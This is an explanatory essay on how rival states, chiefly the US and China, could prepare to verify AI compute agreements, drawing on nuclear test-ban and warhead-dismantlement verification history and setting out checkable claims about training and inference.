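# Preparing now for AI verification between states that do not trust each other

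## Why verification between distrustful states has to be prepared in advance

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement assesses whether another is keeping it. States have used it for decades to support treaties on missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material. Researchers are now asking what it would take to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), especially between rival states.

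Suppose, as a simple case, that the United States and China agree not to build AI models using more than a fixed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted an agreement along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They made verification central because the parties would not trust each other. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder agreement, under which both states could keep training large models but would have to declare every large run beforehand and let the other side monitor it. Under either agreement, each government would fear that the other would sign and then secretly break it.

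Training creates a model or changes an existing one. The result is a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running a finished model to get outputs is called inference. Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors specialised for AI such as Nvidia's data-centre chips, and the capacity of these chips is called "compute". Many verification proposals start from the chips because they are physical objects, so states can place checkable controls on them far more easily than on data or algorithms, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the University of Oxford.

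Under a mutual limit, each state is both a Prover, which tries to show that it is keeping the agreement, and a Verifier, which checks the other side. Unilateral monitoring, such as photographing data centres by satellite or gathering intelligence, needs no help from the Prover. Cooperative verification needs the Prover to take part, for example by admitting inspectors, handing over records or installing equipment.

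### Why a promise is not enough

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) quantifies the fear of secret cheating with a model of two states that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Each state can either keep the pause or advance. Each cell in the table below gives the payoff to state A, then to state B.

| | B keeps the pause | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
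| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In the table's payoffs, survival is worth 1 to a state, and strategic control over what follows is worth another 4, or 2 if the two sides share it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side, and a secret advance against a rival that waits is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan concedes that there is no evidence for the values chosen for survival and control, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

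If B keeps the pause, A gets 2.5 by keeping it too and 3.2 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0.6 by keeping the pause and 1.0 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1.0, when they could each have had 2.5 by keeping the pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the pause doesn't change it, because the payoffs don't depend on what the two governments have said to each other.

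Detection changes the payoffs. Suppose B cheats and A has probability *q* of finding out in time to restart its own programme. If A does, the two return to an open race and B gets 1.0; if not, B gets 3.2. Cheating is then worth *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2, which falls to the 2.5 B would get from honesty when *q* is about 32 percent. On these numbers, a monitoring system that misses two violations out of three would still make cheating worth less than honesty.

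That standard is weak, though, because a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time, and a government that fears a decisive defeat is unlikely to accept those odds. By Gan's formula, holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent takes about six times as much monitoring. At the prices assumed in the example, this would cost each state more than three times what it gains from the pause.

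Detection also has to come in time. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a rival that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would catch up faster, in 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. With the assumed costs, the pause remains worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the pause isn't worth keeping even on the first day. The exact figures depend on Gan's inputs, including the assumption that being overtaken is itself a strategic loss. The cost and speed of monitoring matter more generally, and both depend on equipment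 and procedures that someone has to develop before the agreement starts.

Governments have behaved roughly as the model suggests. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. If governments come to see advanced AI as decisive, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the better guide to how they will approach an AI agreement.

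### What monitoring gives away

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. Monitoring can also reveal information that makes a state easier to attack, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. They point out that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain the shortage of agreements, because a state that wants to convince its rivals can let them inspect. But inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

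Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff. In their bargaining model, a deal must meet two conditions. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter violations, and the information it reveals must not shift the balance of power so far that the monitoring side would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the states keep arming, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

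In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the results to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France, fearing Germany, insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The Cold War followed a similar pattern. The tradeoff between verification and security extends beyond a few unusual negotiations, since Coe and Vaynman estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over two centuries.

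AI looks hard to verify. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. States failed to control nearly every technology that was both hard to tell apart and widely used, because checking it required access deep enough to expose too much else. They expect AI to fall in this "dead zone", since any sign of military purpose would be hidden in the code, and the same code would matter to many other weapons and products. They conclude that states would do better to agree on behaviour than to limit capabilities.

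Harack and colleagues reply that earlier sceptics did not examine privacy-preserving computation, techniques that run an agreed test on secret data and release only the result. This is a serious reply, because a check that revealed only compliance would remove the tradeoff between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets. The scope of the agreement also matters, since a limit on large training runs does not require anyone to sort military from civilian code. Daley places big computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology plants, where one fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster is easy to see from outside, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes in the same week. A monitor who studied its records could learn how fast a state can mobilise compute and which sites do national-security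 work.

Better technology may not ease the problem either. Daley argues that software which helps a Verifier spot a forbidden training run also helps it draw other conclusions from harmless-looking reports. A long series of reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The Prover has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with the tools of five or ten years later, so it hands over less. The Verifier is then less certain and wants more. Daley still considers it conjecture that engineers can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it when the other side is a hostile state.

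*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), however, argues that states could control the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without an ideal balance between transparency and security. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a deal becomes easier as the consequences of having no deal get worse. A government that expected the race to end in disaster would accept more exposure, but it would still want to know how much, which requires testing.

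### Proving that nothing is hidden

A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it is far harder to show that it lacks one, or that no team in the country is working on one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the job accordingly. The Verifier must check that the declared uses of compute are what the Prover claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in data centres the Verifier knows about or in places it does not.

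AI activity is hard to verify even at declared sites. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which also published Harack and colleagues' study, says that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The chips are general-purpose, so a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, but AI has no established equivalent to this objective physical measurement.

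Unilateral monitoring cannot replace verification. Satellite images show the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but neither shows what workloads it runs. Spies and hackers sometimes learn more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they would do so reliably, or that both sides would do so equally well. A government that learns of a violation from a secret source may also be unable to say so in public without exposing the source. Harack and colleagues therefore give unilateral monitoring a supporting role, mainly in catching false or incomplete declarations.

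Verification can still narrow the room for cheating. The Prover declares its sites, chips and activities, and the Verifier tests the declarations and looks for omissions. Because the number of chips is finite, every chip with a confirmed and permitted use is one fewer for a secret project. This accounting could miss chips that a state makes in secret, and a developer might evade it by splitting one large training run among many small data centres, which Harack and colleagues assume will work with little loss of efficiency. Counting chips can therefore give an upper bound on the size of a hidden programme, with some margin of error, but it cannot show that there is none.

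### Which agreements states could check

Governments might agree on things other than a limit on training. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify an example of each, both with what exists now and after five years of serious effort. They give two examples for regulation because the answers for the two differ so much.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
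|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Pooling resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
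| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limitations" are that a state sending knowledge or chips must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse. Research will do little to change that, and trade in civilian nuclear technology has long had the same problem. Pooling resources is easier to verify because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see where the resources go. Weapons remain among the hardest to verify because they move around, their owners can change the software after an inspection, and armed forces are reluctant to let anyone look inside.

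The training limit in the opening example belongs in the row on data-centre computations, the only row that moves from a plain "No" to a plain "Yes". These entries are expert judgements, not measurements, and the "Yes" depends on facilities that do not exist yet. But Harack and colleagues reached it under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve quickly and that a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses of AI.

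Other researchers describe the same gap in less hopeful terms. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with relatively little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical methods until more research, pilot projects and attempts to break those methods have made real progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial but shrinking gap between the security features already sold for cloud computing and those that would withstand a state with physical access to the machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

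*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that where an ideal technical method is missing, governments can often use more access instead, such as physical inspection of data centres. That is probably right, so a lack of finished equipment need not rule out every agreement. But because of the transparency-security tradeoff, more access also brings more security risk. Two governments that had not prepared would have to show each other more than they would with tested tools, and they might refuse an agreement for that reason alone.

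States might also have little warning. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced fairly quick international cooperation, even between rivals. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work on implementation would have to start at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale verification of AI rules. Political interest has begun to grow. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after the last official one. In July, according to IFP, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

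Companies will do part of the preparation for their own reasons. Customers want evidence that a supplier protects their data and runs the model it advertises, and chip makers already sell features that help provide it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that nobody designed them to withstand a great power. In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that industry had laid an important foundation, but that it would be surprising if companies reached the level of secrecy protection that states demand in arms control. It added that someone also had to investigate seriously what states would need to build verification schemes without trusting each other. It is unclear how much of that work will follow from commercial demand, and how much will happen only if governments or philanthropists pay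 for it.

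## What nuclear verification research did before the treaties

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for preparing to verify AI agreements. From 1958, scientists from rival states worked out ways to verify limits on nuclear tests and, later, the dismantling of warheads. They often started years before a treaty, and sometimes no treaty followed.

| Work | Dates | Participants | What followed |
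|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts | July–August 1958 | Four Western and four Eastern bloc states | Partial test ban in 1963, without the monitoring system the experts had designed |
| Project Vela | From 1959 | United States | 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, signed in 1974 |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976–1996 | 27 states in the early sessions, including both superpowers | Comprehensive test ban, agreed in 1996 |
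| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | United States and Soviet Union | Ratification in 1990 of the 1974 limit |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996–2002 | United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No agreement |
| UK–Norway Initiative | From 2007 | United Kingdom and Norway | No agreement |

### The Geneva experts and Project Vela

In the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout pushed both superpowers towards talks on a test ban. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first, because it thought inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The United States wanted controls first, because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, would test in secret. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev,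 refused because he saw a ban as a political matter. He gave way in May, but Moscow treated the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat, while Washington wanted to learn whether a treaty was feasible and sent three junior diplomatic observers.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The delegates soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air or the sea. Underground explosions were much harder to identify, because only seismic waves reveal them and earthquakes make seismic waves too. The experts had data from a single underground nuclear test, the American Rainier explosion of 1957, which yielded 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). They accepted only one way of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards, so every distant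 station should first record an upward movement, while an earthquake should first produce a downward movement at some stations.

This test required clear signals from several stations, so the experts argued about how many stations to build. American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110, with help from existing earthquake stations. Western experts objected that a host could swap a few wires at its own station and make an explosion look like an earthquake. The conference settled on 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, and expected this network to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The experts did not agree on who would decide when a suspicious event called for an inspection.

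*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account, which the CIA released in 1993, describes how measurements influenced the talks. When the Soviet delegation presented theoretical estimates of how far away sound could reveal a test, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real explosions and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviet delegates accepted the Western text with minor changes. After weeks of apparently waiting for instructions, they also agreed that aircraft could collect debris over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board. Scoville concluded that the Soviets would yield to a sound technical position if the West held to it. This is one side's account, but allowing the flights was a real concession for a government so worried about espionage.

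The agreement didn't last. In January 1959, the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, based on new explosions in Nevada, the Geneva network would identify events reliably only from about 20 kilotons. Only two of the eight new explosions had produced usable data. An Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, then testified that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number of such earthquakes was about zero. American scientists also proposed that a tester could muffle an explosion, perhaps by a factor of 300, by setting it off in a huge cavity. The Soviet side refused to consider the new measurements because they came from a different model of seismometer, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was studying how to cheat on it.

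An American panel under Lloyd Berkner reviewed the problem in March 1959. It recommended spending about $18 million a year to improve seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million in national support. The Defense Department's research agency began Project Vela the same year. Under Vela, American agencies set up a worldwide network of about 125 standardised stations and found that instruments in deep boreholes were five to ten times more sensitive. They also lowered the estimate of yearly Soviet earthquakes above the proposed threshold from 100 to 40. Some results were discouraging. Analysts placed a three-kiloton test in New Mexico at a depth of 130 kilometres instead of about 350 metres, so they would have classed it as an earthquake.

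Meanwhile, the negotiators haggled over how many inspections to allow. By early 1963, the United States wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. That July, the two countries and the United Kingdom gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no verification provisions, because each side expected to detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers set off more than 1,500 underground explosions.

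Seismologists found the missing method at about the same time. An earthquake produces surface waves that are, on average, more than six times larger than those from an explosion with deep-travelling waves of the same size. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Earlier research would have removed one obstacle to a full ban, but perhaps not the deciding one. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved one even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

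### Twenty years of seismic trials

The 1958 experts had seven weeks, while a later group had two decades. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a participant's account of that group, begins with Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete and that a permanent group needed a clear political mandate. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data.

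The group first designed a system around the communications available in the 1970s. Analysts at each station would read the arrival time and size of each wave off the record, send these figures by telex over the world's weather network, and send full recordings only on request. The group then ran three large trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000, adding full recordings and satellite links as the technology improved. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results of the first two. The trials mainly used natural earthquakes, so participants could practise continuously without waiting for a nuclear test.

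States negotiated the comprehensive test ban between 1994 and 1996, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, so the third trial was already running while diplomats wrote the treaty. More than 50 nations took part, and the prototype data centre in Arlington gathered data from over 200 facilities and listed 99,212 events. By early 2002, its engineers had transferred their software to the treaty organisation's own centre in Vienna, and many members of the expert group later worked there or represented their countries.

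This is probably the best case for doing technical work before there is political agreement. But the group had worked for 18 years before the negotiations began, and its success did not obviously make them start sooner. Political and institutional obstacles kept the treaty from taking full legal effect for more than a decade after 1996.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a narrower dispute. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were complying, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

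The accusations depended on how analysts convert a seismic reading into a yield. They measure an explosion's magnitude, *m*, and apply a formula fitted to explosions whose yield, *Y*, they know. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two main test sites, with *Y* in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

The formulas for converting seismic magnitude to explosive yield differ between Nevada and Semipalatinsk because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves. An explosion at Semipalatinsk at the permitted limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

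American scientists knew of this problem long before the treaty. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, mention an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 that the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons. In 1977, scientific advisers to the US monitoring network agreed that Soviet readings needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also traced the mistaken claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account for geology. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data on tests of known yield at each site, which would have helped correct the estimates, but only after ratification. The Senate hesitated to ratify partly because the measurements were uncertain, which delayed the data that would have made them less so.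 The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

Officials also misread the uncertainty. The US government rated its seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings from a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But a state that cheats cannot control the direction of the error. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and about the same chance of being measured above 600.

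President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two governments decided to compare methods on real explosions. They signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with both sides' scientists and instruments at each. A test-site manager told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and had no purpose other than the comparison (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

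The results embarrassed the American side. Press reports put the CORRTEX reading for the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency said distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, as planned. Washington declared that the test had complied with the treaty, and the White House praised CORRTEX as effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators completed new verification protocols, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, two years after the experiment and 16 years after the signing.

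The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *Joint Verification Experiment*, credits the project with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main result was the personal contact between the two countries' nuclear physicists. Van der Vink and Paine are more critical. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb before the explosion, so it is useless for finding secret tests, and they argue that the administration promoted it partly to put off a complete test ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who said some colleagues regarded these limitations as virtues. They also compared readings from a station in Norway with the published yields of only four Soviet tests, and found the readings about as accurate as CORRTEX was claimed to be.

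The experiment gave both governments a procedure they could accept, but much of the technical dispute could have ended years earlier. Private groups had also shown that cooperation was possible. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk as part of a project run by an environmental organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

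Checking that a state has dismantled a warhead is harder in one respect than measuring an explosion, because the warhead itself is secret. A radiation measurement good enough to confirm what a warhead contains could also reveal its design. This is also a legal problem, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

Engineers use an information barrier to check an object without revealing its secrets. The host places the object, in a closed container, in front of a detector. The detector takes a full measurement, including secret information, but sends its signals only to a processor inside a sealed enclosure. The processor compares them with limits that both sides have agreed on, and a display shows only "pass" or "fail".

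The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who describes the work in *The Trilateral Initiative*, headed the IAEA office that ran it. The working group first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets, found none, and turned to information barriers. It chose three properties to check: whether the object contained plutonium, whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (the proportion typical of weapons), and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

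A pass did not prove the object was a warhead. The group considered checking that too, but decided it would raise far greater security concerns. The group also had to decide how much cheating the system should catch. It used a threshold of 1 percent of the monitored stock, because it thought diverting more than that might change the strategic balance. In both decisions, the group gave up some certainty to design a system the two states could accept.

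Both sides also have to trust the barrier. The host worries that the device might secretly record the measurement, and the inspector worries that it might show "pass" for anything. If either side is alone with the device, even briefly, the other has reason to doubt it. The UK government therefore requires that both sides approve the equipment, and that it be unable to acquire sensitive information or do anything beyond the agreed tasks.

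The United Kingdom and Norway studied how to meet such a standard. Hoibraten (2011) describes their work as the first collaboration on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain offered to work with other countries in 2005, and research began in 2007 on an information barrier and on managed access, meaning rules for letting inspectors into a sensitive site. The partners designed hardware and software jointly so that neither had to accept a finished device from the other. In June 2009, they rehearsed an inspection in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspecting state without nuclear weapons.

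According to their 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, the partners were still working on the barrier that year, although the device only had to give a one-word answer. They had also begun exercises with students from six countries, including Russia and the United States, to learn what makes inspectors confident in a process. Confidence was fragile even between close allies. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a US–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which friction soon developed because the two teams had different expectations. For example, the inspectors had not expected to have to justify the checks they wanted to make on the equipment.

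The Trilateral Initiative's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. But according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a summary by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, Shea later listed authenticating the instruments among the unresolved issues. Both statements can be true only if authentication is a detail to settle during implementation, and the British and Norwegian experience suggests that it is more than that.

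Even so, the project ended for political reasons. A separate US–Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 drew attention away from it. By November 2001, the two countries were close to completing a model verification agreement and had largely settled arrangements for one storage site each. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and the Putin government was less supportive than its predecessor. In 2002, the parties declared the work a success and stopped. The results still had some value. Scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, and Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new ones.

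### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of these projects produced a treaty by itself. The partial ban of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, the 1988 experiment followed Gorbachev's rise to power, and the Trilateral Initiative failed after both countries changed presidents. But preparation affected what governments could do once they were willing to agree. In 1963 they had no trusted way to monitor underground tests, so they banned only tests elsewhere. In 1996 they already had a seismic network on trial. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that new verification methods near the end of the Cold War widened the options and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

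Research can also delay an agreement. The hasty 1959 analysis made monitoring look far harder than it was, and critics of CORRTEX thought some officials valued further experiments as a way to postpone a ban. A government that did not want an AI agreement could likewise keep asking for more pilots. Agreeing beforehand on what results would suffice would make it harder to stall in this way.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for hardware. An inspector can count AI chips and seal the buildings that hold them, much as one would with warheads, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice. A fixed limit also becomes less useful as methods improve. This happened slowly with the 150-kiloton limit, as more accurate missiles made large warheads less important. With AI it could happen within months, because better algorithms get more capability out of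 the same chips. Equipment and thresholds for AI would therefore need regular revision, whereas the Trilateral Initiative could rely on the properties of plutonium staying the same.

Another difference is that a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so seismologists could improve their methods without entering the other country. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so most research on verifying one has to happen inside data centres. In that respect, the information barrier is a closer precedent than the seismic network. The barrier's principle carries over directly to privacy-preserving computation, as does the problem of trusting the device, and a modern AI chip is far more complicated than a plutonium detector.

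In 1988, the US and Soviet governments controlled the test sites, the bombs and the laboratories, so they could order an experiment. Private companies own most AI chips, so a joint experiment would need a company to lend its machines and accept some risk to its own secrets. But small teams can begin without waiting for a summit. The hardware engineering firm Amodo names Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models in its 2026 post, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes failures as well as successes. This continues Vela's deliberate study of cheating, which the Soviet delegates found so offensive.

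The AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment would be more demanding. American and Chinese teams would measure the same training runs with their own instruments, once in each country, and compare their readings with the runs' actual size, which both sides would already know. Both sides are now interested in joint technical work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation between states and discusses how the two countries could carry out verification research that both would trust.

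## Turning a promise about AI into claims that can be checked

American and Chinese teams would have to agree on what to measure before they could compare their instruments. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so seismologists had to determine whether each explosion exceeded that limit. A promise to "develop AI safely" sets no comparable standard, so two governments could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its developer had kept the promise.

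A checkable claim is narrower than a general promise. It covers particular chips or a particular model over a stated period and comes with a test whose result both sides have agreed to accept. Such claims are relevant to a worry of US Vice President Vance, quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). He did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too.

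The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues turns the broad aim of preventing the premature creation of superintelligence into limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, lists other rules that states might adopt. Developers would have to register every AI system during and after training, deploy only approved systems, even internally, and block specified uses such as fraud.

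Each translation of this kind loses part of the original promise. Baker and colleagues point out that a Verifier could prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train without knowing whether that limit addresses the danger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Two states could therefore fully comply with a compute limit while much of the research continued. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so developers would still need large clusters to find out which ones work.

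### Three claims and the secrets behind them

Amodo gives three examples of claims that verification equipment might support. For each, the table shows what would reveal a breach and what the Prover or the Verifier might have to expose in the process.

| Claim | Evidence of a breach | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| These chips ran only inference | Changed weights, or chip time that the declared inference cannot explain | Customers' prompts and replies; how heavily a state relies on AI |
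| The model being served is the one that passed the agreed tests | Answers that the tested model does not reproduce | The model weights; the Verifier's test questions |
| Training followed the declared code and data | A rerun of part of the training that produces different weights | Training methods and data |

Training and inference look much alike from outside, and Harack and colleagues note that even data on hardware use does not reliably tell them apart. The Verifier therefore needs records of what went into the chips and what came out, and those records contain customers' prompts.

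The inference claim also has a loophole. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and training then strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A cluster could truthfully run only inference and send millions of graded attempts to a hidden site for training, so the claim needs a further rule about where outputs may go. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects the split between training and inference as too coarse because it reveals little about which model ran or why. The draft calls instead for evidence that identifies every pass through a model. On this view, the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work, and a system that could catch it could also catch secret training. But such a detailed record would be far more valuable to a spy.

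To show that it is serving the tested model, the Prover can make a cryptographic commitment to the weights on the day of the test. This is a short string that lets others check later whether the weights are the same, without revealing them. The Verifier then picks some past answers at random, and trusted machines rerun the same prompts on the committed weights. If the new answers differ from the originals, that suggests the Prover used a different model. The record should cover more than the weights, since the same model can do more with a web browser and a program for running code. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took.

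Both sides have something to hide here. A developer who sees the test questions in advance can train a model to pass, so Harack and colleagues advise states to keep part of their tests secret. The Prover must then let a rival run secret code on its most valuable file, and it will worry that the code is copying something. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations" to show that private test code does what its owner declares and nothing else. They concede that these may never be perfect.

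Checking a training run works in a similar way. The Prover commits to the code, the data and snapshots of the weights taken during training, and the Verifier chooses a stretch between two snapshots to rerun. A mismatch shows that something in the declaration is false, but a match is weaker evidence that the declaration is true, because the Prover might have designed the declared code or data to mislead the Verifier. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem. Harack and colleagues add a later check for treaties that forbid certain training data, in which testers look for abilities that the model could only have learned from that data.

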